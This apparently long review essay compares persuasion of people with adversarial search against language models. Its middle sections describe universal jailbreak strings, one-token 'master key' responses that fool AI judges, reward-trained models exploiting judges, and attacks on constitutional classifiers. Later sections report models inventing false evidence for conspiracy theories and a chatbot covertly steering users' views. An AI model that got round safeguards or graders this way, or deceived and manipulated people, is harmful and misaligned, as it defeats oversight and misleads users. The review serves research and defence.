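Suppose 30 percent of one party and 70 percent of another support a new tax, and an article raises support by four points in each, to 34 and 74 percent. The article worked equally well on both parties, but they are still 40 points apart, and most of the first party still opposes the tax. To raise the first party's support to 90 percent, the article would have needed an effect fifteen times as large. Having people read it fifteen times wouldn't produce that effect, because they would learn little from the second reading.

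A small average effect may not mean that everyone moved a little. A four-point average rise could mean that every reader became slightly more favourable, or that four in a hundred changed their minds completely and the other 96 not at all. The same is true of averages in experiments with AI persuaders. In the donation contest, many people gave nothing, $5 or the full $10, so the winning argument's whole advantage could have come from 14 readers in a hundred giving $10 instead of nothing.

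The difference between an argument that sways some people and one that compels everyone matters more to some persuaders than to others. A campaign that needs 51 percent of a divided electorate would pay a great deal for four points. For someone who needs a yes from one particular judge, the same effect would raise the chance of getting it by four percentage points on average.

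## How does search find texts that work on many language models?

Searching for texts that work is much easier with language models than with voters or donors, because anyone can download some models and try thousands of texts on them. But a search can succeed only if some text will make the model misbehave, so the first question is whether such texts exist.

### Why a small bad part is enough

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions such a text always exists. Language models learn from many kinds of writing, some of it kind and some of it vicious, so the paper describes a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

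P = (1 − α)P₊ + αP₋

Here P is the probability the model gives to any text, P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities under the good and bad parts, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone types anything. Training a model to behave well makes α small.

A prompt changes the weights. If the bad part would be much likelier than the good part to produce the text in the prompt, the model's continuation will come mostly from the bad part. The calculation is Bayes' rule again:

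odds on the bad part after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

Let β be the amount each sentence of the prompt adds to the logarithm of these odds. Suppose α is 0.001 and β is 1, so each sentence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The odds start at 1 to 999, and seven sentences make them roughly even. The table also includes the case where the bad part starts out a thousand times rarer.

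| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad part, starting at 1 in 1,000 | Weight of the bad part, starting at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 14 | 99.9% | 55% |
| 17 | over 99.99% | 96% |

Making the bad part a thousand times rarer only doubles the number of sentences needed to reach even odds. The general theorem uses a scale of behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). If the bad part never scores above some negative number γ, then some prompt of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. With α at 0.001, β at 1 and ε at 0.01, that is 13 sentences.

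Some common precautions make the attacker's prompt longer but don't make the attack impossible. If the developer puts instructions to behave well in front of every conversation, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. The defender can also use best-of-n, drawing n answers and showing only the best-behaved one. This adds (log n)/β sentences to the prompt, or about five for a hundred answers when β is 1.

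The guarantee depends on α being above zero, just as Yudkowsky's counting argument depended on ε being above zero. That is a fairly safe assumption, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. The assumption about β is more demanding. The two parts must remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets, so that each new sentence keeps adding evidence. If the good part would often produce the same sentences, perhaps to quote and condemn them, each one adds less evidence. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't show that the model would go on to write several accurate pages about something dangerous.

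Nobody knows how to extract the bad part from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues tested the theory with a substitute, a copy of Llama 2 (an open model from Meta) that they trained to be disagreeable. They gave sentences written by this copy to the ordinary version. About three sentences made the ordinary version disagreeable too, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. This fits the theory, though being disagreeable is a much milder failure than explaining how to make a weapon. Based on their tests, Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that training on human feedback may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which would lower α and raise β.

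The theorem concerns what the model writes, not what the user receives, so it does not apply to a filter outside the model. Such a filter is a separate program that can read the prompt and the answer and block either one. Unlike best-of-n, which must show the user one of its n answers, a filter can show none of them. Wolf and colleagues' prompts would also be poor at getting past a filter, because they consist of sentences typical of bad behaviour, which filters are built to detect.

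The theorem also gives a prompt for each model, not one prompt for all of them, because each prompt comes from one model's bad part, and another model's bad part may be different.

### Which outputs can a prompt reach?

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, ask more generally which outputs some prompt could produce. They borrow their method from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines such as aircraft. An output is *reachable* from a starting text if adding some prompt makes the model produce it.

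They took short passages from Wikipedia and chose a target for the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. Then they searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's top choice. They tried this on three open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, with different kinds of target:

- When the target was the token that really came next in Wikipedia, the search succeeded more than 97 percent of the time.
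- When it was one of the 75 tokens that the model already thought likeliest, the search succeeded at least 85 percent of the time.
- When it could come from anywhere in the model's ranking, from likeliest to least likely, the search succeeded 46 percent of the time on Falcon-7b.

The 46 percent is more surprising than the 97 percent, because the word that really comes next is often one the model already rated likely, while most tokens in its vocabulary would be absurd at any given point in a passage. Prompts of four tokens or fewer turned some of the tokens the model had ranked last into its first choice. Among the targets the search could reach, unlikely ones didn't need longer prompts than likely ones. So a developer who finds that a model almost never produces some output still knows little about how hard it would be to force.

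These percentages are minimums, because the search may have missed prompts that would have worked. Bhargava and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what prompts can do to self-attention, the part of a model that carries information from one token to another. The passage shifts the result, and each added token can offset only a limited amount of that shift. If reaching the target requires offsetting more than k tokens can, no prompt of k tokens will work. A single layer of self-attention thus has outputs it can't produce, like the low-fidelity record player in Hofstadter's dialogue. But the limit loosens as the prompt gets longer, and the proof covers only one layer, while a language model has dozens.

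The experiments also covered only one token of output, and it is much easier to get a model to say "yes" than to get it to do what it agreed to.

### One loss for many requests and models

A text optimised for one forbidden request on one model will probably depend on quirks of both. The searcher can find a more general text by scoring every candidate on many requests and several models together.

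Let S(a, m, r) be the probability that model m complies with request r when text a accompanies it. The search then looks for the text that minimises a single number, called the loss:

L(a) = − Σₘ Σᵣ log S(a, m, r)

The sum runs over all the models and requests in the search, so a text improves more of the terms by exploiting something the models have in common than by exploiting an oddity of one model.

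The logarithm heavily penalizes a text that almost always fails on one of the models. For example, a search might compare two candidate texts for one request on three models. The first text succeeds 90 percent of the time on the first two models and 1 percent of the time on the third, so its loss is 4.8. The second succeeds half the time on all three, so its loss is 2.1. The search selects the second text, even though the first has a higher average success rate, 60 percent against 50. A search that used only the first model would have selected the first text, which almost always fails on the third model.

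The idea came from research on images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found patterns of small changes, nearly invisible to people, each of which made an image classifier mislabel most photographs it was added to. The patterns also worked well on other networks.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, did the same with text. They averaged the loss over all the inputs in a dataset to find a short sequence of tokens that would cause a chosen error when added to any of them. In one task, a model had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs where it did follow, adding a single word found by the search to the second sentence cut accuracy from about 90 percent to below 1 percent. The search used two models, but the same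 words lowered accuracy just as much on a third.

The search was much less successful on pairs of sentences that contradicted each other, where the best words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. In a test of reading comprehension, the aim was to make models answer every "why" question about a paragraph with the same violent phrase. The best trigger did this for 32 percent of questions on the model it was optimised against, 50 percent on one other model and 14 percent on another.

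These were small models built for particular tasks. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied the approach to chatbots that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They used a few small open models to search for a single string of characters that would get an affirmative answer when added to the end of many different harmful requests. Then they tried the strings they found on commercial models whose internals they couldn't inspect. The strings succeeded up to 84 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 percent on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1 percent on Anthropic's Claude.

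Many readers concluded that such strings were universal, meaning both that a string works for nearly every request and that it works on nearly every model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the second claim on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They measured a string's effect by subtracting the result without the string from the result with it, as experiments on people do to measure persuasion.

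The strings worked on some models but not on others. When Meade and colleagues repeated the searches that Zou and colleagues had found most successful, the resulting strings had no effect on average on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Strings optimised against the smaller Llama 2 chat model failed on the larger one, and vice versa. Even strings optimised directly against these models often had very little effect. Three strings made for the larger Llama 2 model raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of four percentage points.

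Most of the difference between models seemed to come from their safety training. Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling had learned from preferences, meaning judgments about which answers are better, and they resisted the strings well. Other models had only learned to copy examples of good answers, including refusals, and the strings easily made them give harmful answers. This weakness did not show up in ordinary tests. Without an attack, one of these models gave harmful answers to only 2 percent of dangerous requests, which made it look almost as safe as Llama 2.

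Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They don't claim that no string could work on every model, and a better search might find one. But for these models, it was much easier to find one string that worked for many requests than one that worked on many models.

### Why would different models share a weakness?

Strings can transfer between models only if the models have some faults in common. Zou and colleagues suggest that their strings worked better on the GPT models because one of the open models they had optimised against, Vicuna, had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT and was therefore partly a copy of it.

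Wallace and colleagues' results also point to shared data. The words that worked best matched known biases in the dataset. If people who write contradictory sentences for a dataset tend to use certain words, models can learn to treat those words as signs of contradiction without comparing the sentences. Three models trained on the same dataset can all learn this shortcut. If the dataset contained no equally reliable words for the other answers, the shortcut would also explain why the search had so much trouble getting models to label contradictions as something else.

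Another explanation is that some triggers resemble meaningful text in the way the model represents them. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a position in space, and text with similar meanings tends to end up in similar places. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that some apparently meaningless triggers lie close to meaningful text of the kind they were optimised to produce. Such a trigger may therefore affect the model much as a page of that text would, which would make it a compressed version of the prompts in Wolf and colleagues' theorem. The paper does not explain why triggers transfer between models, but models that learn from similar writing might arrange meanings in similar ways.

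Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had given a related explanation for images. A classifier divides possible pictures into regions, one for each label, and they found that the boundaries between these regions are correlated. If many boundaries lie in the same direction from the pictures, one push in that direction will move many pictures across a boundary.

All of these explanations predict that transfer depends on how similar the models are, and *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* provides some evidence for this. The models in that study read both pictures and text, and the attacker optimised a picture. Jailbreaks transferred only partially, and only between nearly identical models, such as versions of one model saved at different stages of training. Optimising the picture against a larger group of models that closely resembled the target improved transfer.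 A company that builds several products on one base model should therefore expect them to share more weaknesses than products from rival companies, even if its products behave differently in ordinary use.

### Judges that accept an empty answer

The texts that come closest to a master key are even simpler than these strings. Developers often use one language model as a judge to grade another's answers. The judge receives a question, a correct reference answer and the other model's response, and outputs a verdict on whether the response matches the reference. This should be easy because the judge is given the correct answer.

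*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that went wrong. The researchers were rewarding a model whenever a judge, the large open model Qwen2.5-72B, approved its answers. The model stopped solving problems and started writing only a few words that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept approving. Nobody had set out to attack the judge, but training on its approval had worked as a search for text that would fool it.

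Zhao and colleagues then tested ten responses of this kind, which they call "master keys", on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Some of the responses were phrases that usually come before an explanation, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. None of them answers any question, so every approval is a mistake. The table shows the percentage of mistaken approvals on a set of general questions from many subjects.

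| Judge | Average over the ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On other sets of questions, the rates for some open models came close to 90 percent. This is a remarkable failure for such a simple task, and a model that learned to exploit it could earn high marks without learning anything else. However, these responses work well on only a narrow group of judges. The response that did best on LLaMA3-70B, a punctuation mark, succeeded 0.3 percent of the time on GPT-4o and never on Claude 4. None of the ten responses works on at least half of the questions with every judge in the table.

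Bigger judges were often worse. Perhaps a capable judge that is given the question solves it, then approves the response mostly because its own answer matches the reference. That would fit the finding that removing the question from the judge's instructions helped a good deal. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help and sometimes made things worse.

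Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by a model, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these sentences as wrong answers. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained new judges on the combined set. The new judges had false-positive rates at or near zero for all ten responses, none of which had appeared in the added examples. They also agreed with human markers about as well as the best of the other judges, so they had not simply learned to reject more answers. But these ten responses had been found by attacking other judges, so a new search against the new judges would be a harder test.

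Deliberate search also works on language models used as judges. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) used a small open model, FlanT5-3B, as a surrogate to search for a short phrase that would raise any text's mark when added to the end. The phrases they found also worked on Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and ChatGPT, and could make these models give the top mark whatever the quality of the text.

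Judges that compared two texts and chose the better one were much harder to fool than judges that gave each text a mark. A phrase may raise the mark a judge gives a text without making the judge choose that text over another. Raina and colleagues also had some success detecting their phrases by measuring how improbable each text was according to a language model, because optimised phrases tend to read strangely. A check like this would probably miss the stock phrases in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, because many honest answers begin with them.

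*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies in this area and found significant weaknesses in AI judges generally. The judges described here are mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and they differ so much that we can't assume a new judge has the same faults, or that it has none.

### Filters against universal jailbreaks

Most work on defence has concentrated on *universal jailbreaks*. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines these as ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of requests in some domain and draw out detailed answers. They are universal across requests, but each need only work on one model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues focus on them because an untrained person who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell good advice from bad, so a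 jailbreak that worked on one question in ten would be of little use.

Their defence is the kind of outside filter that Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover. The developers write a list of rules, called a constitution, that describes permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many examples of both kinds, some disguised or translated, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One classifier reads what the user sends to the protected model. The other reads that model's answer as it is written and can stop it mid-sentence.

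Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But that version also refused far too many harmless requests. Compared with the model alone, a later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and needed about 24 percent more computing. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this later version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

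Attackers then took advantage of the two classifiers working separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes users who scattered a forbidden question through harmless material, so that the first classifier missed it, or had the model answer in a code that the second classifier couldn't understand without having seen the question. Two of these tricks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74 percent to 32 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other, so an attacker would get worse advice. But the difference between the two scores suggests that an attacker might find a disguise that weakens the model less.

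The new design uses classifiers that read the question and the answer together. To save compute, it first runs a check that takes very little compute on the internal activity of the model writing the answer. Only exchanges that look suspicious, about 5.5 percent, go to a classifier that takes more. In a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05 percent of requests.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four successive designs, using eight forbidden questions for each. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions, and universal if it got them to all eight.

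| Design | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final system did best, but the numbers are too small to show by how much. If attackers had succeeded as often per attempt against it as against the oldest design, they would have found about one universal jailbreak on average, with roughly a one in three chance of finding none. But the testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find, which suggests that the system is at least hard to break by hand.

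Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the third design in more than half a million attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Automated search soon became stronger. According to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, closed models had been hard to attack partly because attackers couldn't examine their internals. In February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed a search method that works without that access. UK AISI reports using it to find universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens what users send to OpenAI's GPT-5. The jailbreaks also worked on dangerous biology questions that weren't used in the search. The method was much faster than best-of-n, so a defence that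 withstands random attempts may still fail against a search that learns from its failures.

In June 2026 the US government temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone found a jailbreak. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic called the jailbreak potentially "narrow" and "non-universal", and maintained that nobody had found a universal one against Mythos. A narrow jailbreak may still do harm if the one answer it produces is dangerous enough.

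The security firm 0DIN keeps a collection of known jailbreaks and tries them on new models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor, Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5. The last number is a minimum, because the suspension cut the testing short. The fall is still large, and it means that people who copy old jailbreaks from the internet will mostly fail. It is weaker evidence that new searches will fail, since developers can train their filters on known jailbreaks.

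## How strongly, and how evenly, do language models persuade people?

Experimenters can have language models talk to thousands of people and measure how far the people's opinions move, but they can't try thousands of wordings on one person, as attackers do with a copy of a model. The average shift in opinion measures how strong the persuasion is. To see whether it is close to universal, we also need to know how much the shift varied between people and how many people agreed in the end.

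### A contest with champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with several kinds of human persuader. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

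The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to champion debaters. The researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 survey workers to find talented amateurs, and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

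| Persuader | Number of people | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best survey workers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | | 13.9 |

These figures are points on the rating scale, so AI's effect of 13.9 doesn't mean that 14 more people in every hundred changed sides. AI's effect was 4.6 or 6.0 points larger than that of the uncoached debaters, depending on how one combines the experiments.

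The coaching took two four-hour sessions, in which the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see which of their own conversations had worked and what the AI would have said at any stage of them. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that they became only about a point more persuasive, which could easily be due to chance.

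No individual clearly beat the AI either. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points. The estimation method pulls each person's score towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three people scored significantly above the AI, but about 16 would have done so by chance if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

### How even was the effect?

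AI did better than the human persuaders on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also divided the participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits, which gave 49 overlapping groups. AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of them. The lead was larger among people who initially disagreed more with the policy, partly because their views had more room to change, and somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

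These figures measure AI's lead over humans, so they don't show that AI moved every group equally far. The debaters had picked the policies they expected to argue most persuasively, and every persuader argued in favor, so a model that can win support for these ten defensible proposals might do much worse with an indefensible one.

Among participants who had opposed the policy they discussed, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various kinds of human persuader. That is impressive for a quarter of an hour of conversation, but most opponents still did not support the policy. Some of those who changed sides had probably started near the middle. A shift of 14 points moves someone from 40 to 54, which counts as a conversion, but moves someone from 20 only to 34, which is still disagreement.

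The AI also had an easier task than finding one argument that persuades everyone, because it could write something different for each person and respond to their objections. A fixed text is less persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), some participants talked to a model and others read a 200-word message by the same model. With GPT-4o, the conversation moved people 2.94 points more than the message did, or 41 percent more. These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points, as do the figures for GPT-4.5. So one short text had around two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

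Tailoring the conversation to a person's attitudes and demographics made it only slightly more persuasive in that research, as the Oxford academic Felix Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. This is some evidence that different people respond to much the same material. It fits Coppock's finding that messages move Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts, though the effects in that research were larger than the ones Coppock found.

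### More claims, more persuasion

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. To test whether length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to about 55 words. These limits erased the AI's lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

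Hackenburg and colleagues think that length and speed helped because they let the AI present more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could detect no remaining difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. Consistent with this, slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they felt they had learned by about 12 points, but lowered their ratings of how enjoyable it was to talk to by only about 6.

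However, the researchers randomly varied speed and length, not the number of claims. The debaters also don't fit the pattern neatly. Coaching led them to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent rise, but they still made fewer than five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. The champions' claims may have been better chosen, or something other than claims may have compensated for their making fewer.

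It's also unclear why more claims would help. Each one might add a little, people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular reader. Suppose each claim had an independent 2 percent chance of changing someone's mind. Twelve claims would then persuade 22 percent of people, and 37 claims would persuade 53 percent. This is the best-of-n formula again, except that the speaker presents every candidate and the reader selects. This third explanation would also account for how a model could persuade many different people without knowing much about them.

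Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a fast stream of long messages may leave people less chance to object. People may also be less inclined to argue with a machine. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), all the participants talked to a language model, but some believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind. The topics included whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may argue back more about things they care about.

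### What happens when the claims are false?

Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that people resist invented facts. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with people's sense of having learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

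Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, directly tested whether language models can persuade people of falsehoods. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

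| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

These are before-and-after changes, measured without a control group. But in earlier experiments of this kind, people who talked to an AI about an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs. The participants had also chosen theories they were undecided about, so committed believers and sceptics would probably have changed their beliefs less.

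When allowed to lie, GPT-4o was about equally good at persuading people to believe conspiracy theories and persuading them not to. One participant was 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o argued for the theory, then fell to 10 percent after a second conversation in which the model corrected its own false claims. Few people's confidence changed this much, but the case shows that one reader's conviction can be very weak evidence.

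Telling the model to use only accurate arguments more than halved how much it raised belief in conspiracy theories, but didn't significantly change how much it lowered belief in them. Debunking had been about as strong as promotion and became 2.4 times as strong. Part of the reason is that the model failed to promote the theory in 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often started by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

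When it did promote the theory, the accurate model was still 64 percent as effective as the standard version. It selected suggestive facts and left out the context, as Anna does with Bob in Breakey's example. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. Fact-checking each claim separately would catch little of it.

An instruction to be accurate also helps only if whoever controls the model wants to give it. The last three models in the table had explicit permission to invent evidence, and they nearly always complied when told to promote the theory. GPT-5.2 had the same permission, but it argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a capable model that mostly refuses such instructions, though the developers of the other three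 had not.

People varied widely around these averages. When the first model argued against a theory, 16 percent of participants moved 40 points or more in its direction, compared with 7 percent when it argued for one. Costello and colleagues estimated how much a person's final belief would depend on which side the model argued. The difference was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI moved further in both directions, while people who used it often were harder to move. Party, age, race and religiosity made no reliable difference, so people within each group can still differ this much even when a lead holds across 45 groups.

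Participants were more careful in public than in private. Costello and colleagues asked some of them to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. Conversations arguing against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while those arguing for it increased that share by at most 9 points, even with models that had changed private beliefs by about 20 points.

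### Opinions, actions and time

Most of the change in opinion doesn't last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people from their first three experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after one month, so much of the fading may happen early.

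Even a 1.9-point effect is surprising many months after a single chat with a stranger. That it lasted is also evidence against participants having merely told the researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. But someone who needs a lasting majority would have to talk to people repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

It matters less that persuasion fades if the person acts straight away. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. Most of the AI's advantage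 over the canvassers came from larger donations, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

Linch, a writer at the research organisation Forethought, objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. The firm's own record supports this objection, since it had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. The canvassers were also typing to strangers, and might have done better face to face.

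Changing people's opinions can also take different skills from changing their behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI increased the signing of real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. However, across models and strategies, the effect on signing was uncorrelated with the effect on opinions.

### Does it happen in ordinary life?

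All of these participants had agreed to take part in a study and then sat through the conversation. Some experiments have come closer to ordinary politics. In one that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, people talked to a model that supported a leading candidate in a current election. Olejnik, in *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*, identifies the elections as the 2024 US presidential race and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations changed preferences more than campaign videos usually do, and as in the British research, relevant facts and evidence seemed to account for most of the effect. The researchers had still arranged for these voters to listen to the model.

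Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, removed much of that artificiality. This is the same Joshua Kalla who, with Broockman, had found that campaign contact has almost no average effect on general elections. The field experiment randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups, each with a chatbot to use for eight weeks:

- One group's chatbot secretly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
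- Another group had an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group had an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary from person to person), and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

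The two treatments differed in more than secrecy. The covert chatbot could make its case only when economic policy came up, and most people rarely mention that when asking for help with an email. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot with a hidden agenda changes few minds about topics like this in ordinary use, but weaker evidence about topics that users ask about every day.

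The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a larger but messier test. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the evidence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of the spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had produced a late swing that pollsters partly missed, Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

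This rules out an overwhelming effect, but not a modest one. A four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point Republican gain, and advertisements that had already run for weeks would have influenced the polls too. An AI-generated advertisement also differs greatly from the conversations in the experiments, since nobody can argue with it and it makes far fewer than 37 claims.

A few campaigns did try conversations, using chatbots to text voters. One reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 14 points, the average effect across all 100,000 would have been about a quarter of a point.

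### Weak persuasion or scarce attention?

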